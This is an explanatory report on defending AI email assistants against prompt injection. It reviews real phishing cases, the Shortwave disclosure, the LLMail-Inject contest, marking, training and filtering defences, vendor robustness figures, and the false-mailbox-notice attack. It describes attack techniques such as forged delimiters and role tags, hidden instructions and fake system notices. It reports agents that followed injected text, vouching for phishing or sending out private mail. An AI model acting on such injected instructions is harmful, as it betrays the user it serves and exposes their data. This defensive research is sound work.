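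A developer could write this rule into the system prompt, and some evidence suggests that this helps. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent and make it leak a secret. The agent's prompt told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, never to run code from emails or reveal credentials because of anything an email contained. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. This is a good result, but it covers only one model and one secret, and a written rule still relies on the model following it every time. Mara can get a firmer guarantee by giving the agent no tool that runs code while it handles mail.

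### What has turned up in real mail

Hidden text is now common in phishing emails, although most of it contains no instructions. Between April and July 2026, Barracuda counted more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that hid harmless filler, such as stories and project notes, to look innocent to filters. Cisco Talos found attackers using hidden text to confuse filters that check an email's language. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* argues that most hidden text is this older kind of scanner evasion, and becomes prompt injection only when it contains an instruction meant to manipulate a model.

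Microsoft found the same thing at a larger scale with a rule it had built to detect emails that used tag characters to smuggle instructions to AI assistants. On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages, and the next day more than 1.3 million. Traffic stayed heavy on weekdays for about three months and peaked at 2.37 million messages in one day. When Microsoft examined a sample, it found no instructions for an AI. The senders were advertising dubious business loans and had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise them. Microsoft's own filter still flagged over 99% of the messages through checks that didn't depend on spotting the characters.

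Some real emails contain instructions aimed at models, but most known examples target security scanners. A fake Booking.com invoice sent in September 2025 contained hidden text telling any language model to classify it as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*.

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security reported that the well-known kind of injection, which openly orders a model to misbehave, made up less than 1% of what they saw. Far more often, attackers hid irrelevant text to influence how a scanner classified the email. One phishing email contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter, and another contained a passage from a romance novel. Sublime's system caught both. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases that week and that they had not seen the tactic work.

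A month later Sublime found a more elaborate attempt. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a password-stealing campaign whose emails included text disguised as technical data from the recipient's browser. Part of the text was in the first person, apparently so that the scanning model would take it for its own reasoning. Sublime's system flagged these emails too. The added text was small and grey and sat below a long blank space, so a cleaning rule that removes only invisible text would have left it in.

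The closest case to Mara's is an email campaign that Barracuda described in research published on 7 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the campaign combined an ordinary trap for the recipient (a password-protected attachment with the password in the message) with hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain and listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the report doesn't show that any assistant followed the hidden instructions.

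None of these accounts of real mail shows a hidden instruction succeeding. Wilson told ReversingLabs that he had seen signs of experiments but no evidence of a routine, large-scale technique. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell email protection and report what their products caught. Their figures would probably leave out an injection that worked, and the victim might never learn that a summary had been wrong. Bertiger and Wescott also expect few attacks on agents that manage mailboxes until more people use them, so attacks may be rare now partly because there are few targets like Mara.

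### What cleaning leaves in place

An attacker hides text mainly to keep people and filters from noticing it, but the model may follow the same words in plain view. *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a 2025 investigation of Shortwave, an email program that adds an AI assistant to a Gmail account. Heinzelmann and Port first tried tricks that usually got past other models' defences, but these failed. They then added a polite, fully visible request to include a certain harmless word in the summary, and the assistant complied.

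The two researchers, from the security firm ERNW, hid their later requests from the recipient. The assistant then defended a phishing email as genuine and displayed its links as though they led to Shortwave's own site. Other requests made the assistant save an advertisement to its permanent memory and repeat it in every answer. It could also be made to search the inbox and build a link that would send the text of a private email to the attacker if the user clicked it. In the last tests, the user didn't have to open the hostile message. Clicking Shortwave's ready-made command to organise the inbox or find urgent mail fed the message to the model.

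Data could be sent out without a further click only if a web-browsing feature, off by default, was on and the user had turned off its confirmation box. Shortwave replied within a day of the report. It began showing users exactly what the assistant saved to memory, added a warning before links open, and instructed the model to be cautious about hidden instructions. None of the changes Heinzelmann and Port list removes hidden text from incoming mail. Removing it would not have stopped their first request, which was visible.

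In Forcepoint's September 2026 follow-up study, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, Ahmed (2026) reports that forged content in an email thread could change the summary without hidden text or instruction-like wording. The study used six test emails, with the false content in plain view, after 30 blank lines or hidden by styling. Cleaning would remove the hidden version, but it can't detect that a visible earlier message in a thread is forged.

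Mara's stranger could similarly write in the invoice, in ordinary black text, that the new supplier needs a copy of the firm's latest bank statement to open an account. No cleaning step would remove that sentence, because an honest supplier might have written it.

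## Marking, training and filtering against injected instructions

Cleaning does not remove the visible request for a bank statement in Mara's invoice, so the request reaches the reading model. Developers can make the model less likely to obey it by marking the email so the model can tell which words came from outside, training the model not to follow instructions in those words, or running the email through a filter that looks for injected instructions. All three rely on statistical judgements about text, and attackers have beaten each of them in tests.

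### Marking the email as data

Delimiters are strings that mark where a passage begins and ends. Mara's extension can put a pair of them around each email and use its system prompt to instruct the model to treat everything between them as material to summarise. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can type it into the message, and the words after it will seem to come from Mara or the developer. The developer can make the delimiter very hard to guess by including a random string that changes with every request.

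Attackers can also imitate the tags that mark the roles in a conversation. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. The top-ranked teams often typed such tags into their emails so that the model would mistake the text for a new request from the user. The organisers stripped the tags from incoming mail in the second round, and Mara's cleaning software should do the same.

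Microsoft's Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, has three variants. Delimiting wraps the email in random delimiters. Datamarking also replaces every space between them with a marker, so that "our invoice for March" becomes "our^invoice^for^March". The system prompt specifies the marker and tells the model never to follow instructions in text that contains it. An attacker who forges a delimiter then gains little, because the words after it still carry the marker.

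In the third variant, encoding, the system converts the whole email into Base64 or a similar scheme and tells the model to decode it and treat the result as data. The stranger's sentence never appears in the context window as a readable request. But only a strong model can reliably read long encoded passages, and one misread digit in an account number would make Mara's invoice wrong.

Marking needs no second model and only lengthens the prompt, but it may make the model understand the email less well. The contest used delimiters and datamarking together, and once the context was long, almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3-medium, a fairly small open-weight model. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't handle the formatting. If so, it would also have failed to summarize ordinary emails. Before relying on marking, Mara should compare summaries of the same ordinary emails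 with and without it.

Microsoft combines Spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

A mark only helps if the model acts on it, and training can make that more likely. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the best-known scheme, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It ranks the developer's system prompt first, the user's request second, and third-party content, such as web pages and tool results, last. Some training examples contain lower-ranked text that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and the model learns to answer as it would have without that text. In other examples, it learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish.

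StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025), gives the model two fields, one for the instruction and one for the data. Special separators mark the fields, and ordinary software deletes those separators from any incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. The model learns to answer only the instruction field from examples with and without injections in the data field. This is close to the parameterised prompt that Willison wished for in 2022, but the boundary between the fields still depends on what the model has learned.

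SecAlign, from an overlapping group of researchers, adds an example of what the model should avoid. Suppose the model is told to summarise an email that contains an invoice for £400 followed by a request for a poem about the sea. The three methods would turn this case into training material as follows.

| Method | How the example presents the email | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | As content ranked below the request | The summary it would have written without the extra sentence |
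| StruQ | In the data field | A summary of the invoice, as the only correct answer |
| SecAlign | In the data field | The summary as the preferred answer and the poem as the rejected one |

SecAlign trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a model to favour one answer over another. For an input $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces the quantity

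$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. $L$ falls when the model makes the summary more likely, relative to the poem, than the frozen copy does. The formula scores only the examples in the training set, so researchers can find out only by testing whether the model generalises well enough to ignore an injection with unfamiliar wording.

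Mara can choose a model that has had this kind of training, but she can't add it to a closed model herself. The training also helps her less than it would help most people, because it teaches a model to ignore requests in the data, while her acting agent is meant to carry out requests that arrive by email. It doesn't teach the model which of those to refuse.

Developers also need a supply of new attacks to train against. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained through self-play to find such attacks automatically, then used to make its other models more robust. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

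### Filtering messages before or while the model reads them

A text classifier is a model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. It scores each message, and the software flags those whose scores pass a threshold. The classifier is fast, but its input is usually only the message's text. This is a serious limitation with email, because legitimate emails are full of instructions such as "please send the report" and "can you forward this".

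A developer can use a second language model as a judge, giving it each email and a description of prompt injection and asking whether the email contains an injection. The judge can consider the purpose of a sentence, so it copes better with unfamiliar wording. However, it adds a model call for every email, and because it also reads the stranger's text, an attacker may be able to influence it too.

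TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and several of the same colleagues developed, looks inside a model instead. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. TaskTracker records the activations once the model has read the user's request, and again once it has read the email. If the email has changed what the model is about to do, the difference between the two should show it. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, turns the difference into a score:

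$$s = \sigma\left(w \cdot (h_{after} - h_{before}) + b\right)$$

The vectors $h_{before}$ and $h_{after}$ hold the activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The method needs access to a model's internals, which suppliers of closed models don't offer. The contest organisers therefore ran TaskTracker on open-weight models to screen emails meant for GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. This works, but it measures how the email affects the screening model, which may react differently from the model that reads the email.

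| Filter | What it has to go on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The words of the message | Little computing time, but many missed attacks |
| Language model as judge | The message and a description of what to look for | A second model call for every message |
| Activation probe | How reading the message changes a model's internal state | Access to an open-weight model and the hardware to run it |

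A newer filter compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how far the embedding of an injected message lay from that of a clean counterpart. On re-annotated data from the contest, recall ranged from 82% to 95% depending on the embedding model, with false positive rates of 1.7% to 5.5%. These results look good for a lightweight filter, but the test supplied a clean counterpart for every message, which Mara doesn't have for a stranger's invoice. Half of the test pairs also contained attacks, and the method set its threshold aiming to flag about half, whereas perhaps one in a thousand of Mara's emails is an attack. Sekar and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the filter, and they recommend it only as a first line of defence.

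### The LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject is the most useful public evidence for someone in Mara's position, because it tested an email assistant with several defences against attackers who knew about those defences. It drew 839 participants, who made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the second from March to April 2025. Teams could win cash prizes for solving harder problems or solving them early.

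Each participant wrote the subject and body of an email. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past any filter, and make the model call its email tool with the right recipient and the right content. The organisers varied the difficulty over four levels:

1. The user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails, and the attacker's email was the second.
2. The user asked for a summary of the ten most recent emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
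3. The user asked about a named project, and a search tool supplied the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email therefore had to look relevant enough for the tool to select it.
4. The user asked about a quarterly budget, again through the search tool. The attacker also had to make the model find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

The five defences were Spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield as the text classifier, a language model as judge, TaskTracker, and all four combined. With two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, this made 40 combinations in the first phase. Participants knew how each defence worked, and after every attempt they learned which steps had succeeded. They didn't know the system prompt, the exact delimiters or the names of the tool and its arguments, and they couldn't read the model's output. The stranger who writes to Mara gets much less feedback,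 unless he buys the same product and practises on his own mailbox.

Phase 1 received about 371,000 submissions, of which 362,000 reached the model. The counts at later stages depend on whether a filter flagged the email. The organisers let the model process flagged emails too, to record what would have happened without the filter.

| Step | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
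| Model called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Correct recipient as well | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Correct content as well | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 submissions in the bottom left-hand cell, less than 1% of the total, were complete successes. The rate is low partly because a team might send hundreds of failed drafts before one worked. Nearly 19% of flagged emails triggered the tool, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. The unflagged column includes every submission against Spotlighting alone, which has no filter. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off, because the wording that influences the model most strongly is also the easiest to detect.

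The successful attacks were often unremarkable. One email read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent and offered pizza and beer in return. Phi-3 tended to follow blunt commands, whereas attacks on GPT-4o-mini had to make the extra action look like part of its task.

### How well each defence held

The organisers later reran the detectors on every email that had made a model call the tool, 25,323 from Phase 1 and 3,688 from Phase 2, to measure each detector's recall, the share of real attacks it flagged. They also calculated a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a given combination that eventually solved it. The table shows that rate for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini. It also shows the average number of attempts a successful team made before its first success, across all four levels of Phase 1.

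| Defence | Recall, Phase 1 | Recall, Phase 2 | Team success rate, level 4 | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60.4% and 67.8% | 42.5% and 48.7% | 0.600 | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Flags nothing | Flags nothing | 0.529 | – |
| TaskTracker (three models) | 76.1% to 94.9% | 89.6% to 99.8% | 0.440 | 159 |
| Judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 0.318 | 506 |
| All combined | 99.8% | – | 0.166 | – |

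The judge flagged 99.4% of the Phase 1 attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that took it on at level 4 beat it. The results differ because recall is an average over many emails, most of them aimed at some other defence, while a team facing the judge could keep rewriting until something worked. The average was 506 attempts, with a standard deviation of 948, so some teams needed far fewer. Recall is therefore useful to Mara for judging how a filter would do against attackers who send the same thing to everyone, but much less useful for judging how it would do against someone determined to rob her firm in particular.

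Combining filters helped most where the individual filters were weak. Together, the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker caught 95.6% of the Phase 1 attacks, compared with 60.4% for the classifier alone. Adding any of them to the judge raised its recall only from 99.4% to between 99.6% and 99.8%.

In Phase 2, nobody solved the GPT-4o-mini combinations with all the defences switched on. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the improvement. Between the phases they updated the classifier, ran TaskTracker on newer models, rewrote the judge's prompt, added defensive system instructions, removed special tags from the emails, and introduced a blocklist of Phase 1 attacks and their paraphrases. They can't tell how much each change contributed. Phase 2 also used only levels 1 and 2 and had far fewer participants. The attacks seem to have become harder to detect, since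 the old classifier's recall fell from 60.4% to 42.5% on the Phase 2 emails. Team success rates also depend on which problems teams chose to attempt, though the ranking of the defences stayed similar when the organisers counted only teams that had solved several.

GPT-4o-mini resisted attacks best at level 1, where it read two emails, and did worse with ten. The attacker's email was also in a different position at level 1, so the number of emails may not fully explain the difference. Even so, the reading model in Mara's extension currently takes in many emails at once, and summarising each one separately would prevent it from mixing up one sender's words with another's.

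### The same attacks on newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3 are now old, so the organisers replayed the collected attacks word for word on four models that had not been in the contest.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% |

Meta SecAlign is a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the preference pairs described earlier. On the standard tests AgentDojo and SEP, attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time. On comparable tests of agents, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Those tests build their attacks from a few templates, and a model or filter can learn to resist the templates without learning to resist attacks that people write.

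The replay can't show which kind of training against injection works best, because the four models also differ in size, training data and safety procedures. Abdelnabi and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. The percentages also depend on which attacks were included in the replay, so they don't show how likely an attack in a stranger's next email is to succeed.

The attacks also worked for tasks other than sending email. When the team reworded successful emails for GPT-4o, 28% of those meant to upload a file to the attacker's server worked, as did 45% of those meant to delete calendar entries. A filter tuned only to catch requests to send email would leave the other tools in Mara's inventory exposed.

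Later models did better on one small test. The team had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked in the contest. Of these, 90 (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and only 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the attacks after seeing them fail, so an attacker who did might succeed against GPT-5.2 more often.

### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

Recall says how many attacks a filter catches. Mara also needs to know how often a flagged message really is an attack, and this depends heavily on how many attacks she receives. If $N$ emails arrive in a day and $a$ of them are attacks, a filter with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ gives

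$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\,a}{r\,a + f\,(N - a)}$$

Suppose one of her 1,000 daily emails is an attack, and her filter has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. Each day it would flag about 50 of the 999 harmless messages and an average of 0.6 attacks, so about 1.2% of flagged messages would be attacks. Someone would have to open about 84 flagged messages for every attack found, and two in five attacks would still get through unflagged. If attacks came once a week instead, about 0.17% of flagged messages would be attacks.

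The 5% in this example was the limit the contest organisers set when they calibrated their filters. They tested the filters on 1,000 real office emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. The text classifier flagged none of the emails, the judge flagged 5%, and the two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. All the filters combined flagged 10%.

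The judge therefore gives Mara about as many false alarms as the classifier in the first example. With its Phase 1 recall of 99.4%, it would catch nearly every attack like those in the contest, but only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

The same judge had raised no false alarms on the organisers' synthetic emails, but a filter that sometimes raises them can still pass a small test without a mistake. As a rule of thumb, if a filter makes no errors on $n$ messages, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about $3/n$. The organisers used 300 synthetic emails to calibrate their filters. A clean result on 300 messages is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1%, which would mean ten false alarms a day for Mara.

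| Filter and assumption | Harmless messages flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% recall, 5% false positives | 50 | 1.2% |
| Judge, with the 5% measured on Enron mail | 50 | 2.0% |
| Judge, with the 1% that 300 clean results can't rule out | 10 | 9% |
| All filters together, with the 10% measured on Enron mail | 100 | 1.0% |

Even the 3/n rule assumes that the test messages resemble the mail the filter will process. The synthetic emails were short and tidy, while the Enron ones were longer and full of forwarded threads, signatures and ordinary requests. An accounts office's mail differs from both, so Mara should test the filter on her own. She could run it for a week without acting on its flags and count how many of her 7,000 messages it marks. If it marks none, her false alarm rate is probably below one every two days.

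The classifier's lack of false alarms on 1,000 Enron emails is more reassuring than the judge's on the synthetic set, because it is consistent with at most about three false alarms a day. Mara might reasonably let a filter with few false alarms but poor recall quarantine messages, and use one with more false alarms but high recall for a less disruptive step, such as summarising a flagged message without passing any action items to the acting agent. False alarms would then cause her some inconvenience, but she wouldn't lose any invoices.

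### Developers' own figures

Most companies that sell models now publish some measure of resistance to injection, but they measure different things. The fullest figures are for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described in its *System Card* (2026) in July. One of the tests comes from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests. The test used 1,130 distinct attacks over 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

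| Model | Test and attempts | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, one attempt | Apparently off | 0.2% attack success |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | Apparently off | 2.0% attack success |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Off | 3.70% attack success |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | On | No successful attacks |
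| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Unclear | 97.13% robustness |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attempts | Unclear | 2.3% attack success |

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card that compares models on the same test. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison and its own model did best, but the attacks came from another company.

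OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol isn't on that scale. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores, where higher is better, of 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection. The remaining 2.87% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used its own test and 2.87% is the share of test cases that failed, not the chance that an attacker gets through within 15 tries. An earlier OpenAI score had a similar problem. VentureBeat noted that the card for GPT-5.5 covered only one route, connectors to outside services, and only attacks that OpenAI already knew.

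An outside tester measured Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%, so it is more independent than a figure a developer publishes about its own model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models came close behind, while injections succeeded against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results from version 2.0 of its injection test. If Anthropic's July figures came from an earlier version, Argon's 2.3% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be ranked against each other.

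Gray Swan's public contest used yet another definition of success, counting an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The contest's 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as British and American government institutes. If an agent had sent Mara's bank statement to a stranger and then told her, the attack would have counted as a failure, so these rates probably understate her risk.

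The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported, gave a success rate of 17.8% for a single attack on the model when it operated a computer through the screen. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a coding result is almost no help in predicting how well an assistant that reads email would resist attacks.

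Safeguards matter as much. In Anthropic's browser test, when Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards around Opus 5 include probes that check what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen. Mara benefits only if her supplier uses these safeguards, and a browser extension that simply calls the model may not include them.

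The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test of 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 had already achieved the same result with safeguards on and reasoning off. Zero successes in a test, like zero false alarms, doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2.3% per scenario, and real attackers will look for scenarios the test left out.

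The improvement from 31.5% to 3.70% without safeguards is probably more informative, since it shows that the model itself has become much harder to mislead. But even a small success rate matters for a mailbox that anyone can write to. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, Gray Swan's single-attempt figure for Opus 5, one attempt a day would give roughly even odds of at least one success within a year. The real odds for Mara may be a good deal lower, because the attempts aren't independent and most attackers are less skilled than the people who supplied Gray Swan's attacks.

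## Checking a proposed action before it is carried out

Suppose the stranger's request gets past the cleaning software, the marking and the filters, and Mara's acting agent writes a tool call to email the firm's bank statement to an outside address. The statement has not been sent yet, so the software that carries out the tool call can first check whether Mara would want to send it.

### Four questions about a tool call

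1. **Is the format valid?** The function exists, the address looks like an address, and the attachment is a real file.
2. **Is the action permitted?** The agent's credentials and rules allow it to use this function with these values.
3. **Does it follow from what the user asked?** The action is a sensible step in a task that Mara set.
4. **Is the stated reason true?** If the agent is acting because a supplier has moved or a delivery has failed, that really happened.

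Software can check the format of an action without interpreting what the action means. If two tool calls attach the same bank statement, one addressed to the firm's accountant and the other to a stranger, both pass, because the software only compares each value with the type the function requires. An agent that carries out every well-formed call, as Mara's does, therefore makes no semantic check. A permission check adds little in her case, because her agent is allowed to write to anyone.

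An action can also fit the request and still be wrong. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to summarise the customer reviews on a web page. The page contained forged data about its buttons, which led the agent to mistake "Buy Now" for "Read More" and click it. Opening a long review is a reasonable step towards summarising it, so the attacker didn't have to tell the agent to buy anything.

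Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that individually authorised actions can cause harm in combination. Software that checks each call in isolation can therefore miss some attacks, so the check needs a record of what the agent has already done in the same task.

### The check as a procedure

The four questions fit into a short procedure that runs after the agent proposes an action and before any software carries it out.

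```
function check(action, request, earlier_actions):
    if the format of action is invalid:
        return BLOCK
    if action is outside the agent's permissions:
        return BLOCK
    if action does not follow from request, given earlier_actions:
        return ASK_USER
    for each fact that this type of action depends on:
        answer = look up the fact in a record the sender cannot change
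        if answer is "false":
            return BLOCK
        if answer is "unknown":
            return ASK_USER
    return CARRY_OUT
```

The `request` value has to hold Mara's own words, which the software should save before the agent reads any mail. If the software used the summary instead, the stranger's line about the bank statement would count as part of the request, and the action would appear to follow from that request.

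A developer should also list in advance the facts the software will check for each type of action. For a payment reply, the list might include whether the supplier is in the firm's records and whether the address matches the one on file. If a model drew up the list from the email, the sender could influence which facts the software checked.

Exact rules can check whether a proposed action is correctly formatted and permitted, and a database lookup can settle many factual questions about it. Deciding whether the action follows from a request usually takes a language model, which can make mistakes. That model should be given as little text from unknown senders as possible.

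### Three proposals from Mara's mailbox

Mara's standing order tells the agent to carry out any action item, so almost any action would follow from it. Suppose she replaces it with a narrower order to summarise today's mail and draft replies to suppliers who ask whether the firm has paid them. She hasn't yet reduced the agent's permissions.

| Question | Show Mara a summary | Draft a reply to a known supplier | Send the bank statement to an outside address |
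|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the agent has full access |
| Follows from her request? | Yes | Yes, the supplier asked about a payment | No, only the email asks for it |
| Reason true? | No outside fact needed to show it | Yes, the ledger shows the payment and the address matches | Unknown, since the firm has no record of this company |
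| Result | Shown | Saved as a draft | Held until Mara decides |

The summary passes even if it repeats a sender's lie, because the check covers only whether to show the summary. The software should therefore attribute claims to the sender ("the sender says the account details have changed") so that Mara doesn't mistake them for verified facts.

In the bank statement case, the procedure stops at the third question. If the model judging relevance had wrongly let the action through, the lack of a supplier record would still have stopped it. The company may be honest, so the procedure refers the request to Mara instead of discarding it.

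### An attack built on false mailbox notices

Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) designed an attack that gives the agent a false reason to act. Their emails imitate technical notices about a mailbox problem, such as full storage or a failed delivery, rather than openly competing with the user's request. Each email then gives a supposed rule for handling the problem and presents the attacker's goal as the repair that the rule requires. An agent that treats the notice as genuine will carry out the "repair" so that it can continue with the user's task.

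In their notation, simplified here, the agent works in two steps. It first infers the state of the mailbox, $E_t$, from everything in its context, $C_t$, and then chooses an action $a_t$:

$$E_t = \Phi(C_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(C_t, E_t)$$

The agent could query the email service for the true state $E_t$, but instead infers it from what it has read, including the attacker's email. Wu and colleagues found that the toolkits they examined validated parameters and permissions but never checked claims about the mailbox against the mailbox itself.

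The attack had four possible goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing emails from the victim's account, giving the user a false answer, and filling or emptying the mailbox. For each pairing of a goal with one of six models, another language model wrote five attack emails. The researchers tried each email on agents built with four popular frameworks, for a total of 480 trials. They judged success by observable effects, such as a private message arriving in the attacker's test account.

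| Method of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four standard templates | 4.6% to 8.1% |
| Email written freely by a model that knows only the goal | 14.4% |
| The same, written in the style of a mail administrator | 22.5% |
| TAP, which rewrites an attack repeatedly using feedback from another model | 33.1% |
| False mailbox notice with a rule and a repair | 73.5% (353 of 480) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, at 57.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least resistant, at 85%. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 may do better than these six.

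The administrator's tone explains only part of the result. When the team removed the false notice and kept the rest, the attack's success rate fell to 23.1%. When they kept the notice but removed the reasoning that linked it to the attacker's action, the rate fell to 40.4%, so some agents inferred the supposed repair without that reasoning.

Two people also read the models' visible reasoning in all 353 successful attacks. In every case, the model accepted the false notice, concluded that the problem was holding up the user's task, and chose the attacker's action to fix it. A model's visible reasoning doesn't always show what caused its choice, but the results without the notice support the same explanation.

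The model showed caution in only 76 of the 127 failed attacks: it questioned the notice or rejected the proposed repair in 48, refused in 16, and asked for confirmation in 12. In the other 51, the agent completed only part of the attack, used the wrong tool, produced an effect that didn't meet the test's definition of success, or ran into a technical limit. An attacker who kept trying might succeed in some of those cases.

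The team tested the 63 real applications with made-up private emails. They ran each application with all six models on Gmail, and with GPT-5.2 on up to ten mail services. The attack worked on every combination, but the team could keep trying until it did. On Gmail, the 378 combinations took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts succeeded. Of the 63 applications, 57 acted without asking the user to confirm each action. The reports led to 16 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but the vendors hadn't fixed the flaws when the revised paper came out.

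### Auditing the agent's reasoning

Wu and colleagues repeated the trials with eleven defences, one at a time. The three that made a large difference all examined what the agent was about to do.

AlignmentCheck deals with the third question. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an experimental part of a set of open-source guards from Meta. A second, larger language model reads the agent's reasoning during a task and compares it with the user's goal. In the paper's example, a travel-planning agent reads a review site containing hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an attacker. When the agent switches from planning the trip to summarising the chat, the second model should detect the change, and the software stops the agent before it contacts the attacker's site.

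The false-notice attack still succeeded in 37.5% of trials with AlignmentCheck in place. An agent that has accepted the notice never openly abandons the user's goal. It reasons from the request to the supposed fault and then to the repair, and someone who doesn't know the notice is false may find nothing wrong with this reasoning.

### Limiting actions to what the task needs

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a rule checker between the agent and its tools, and writes new rules for each task to determine which tool calls are permitted. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and can set conditions on the values passed to it, such as a particular recipient. The checker applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

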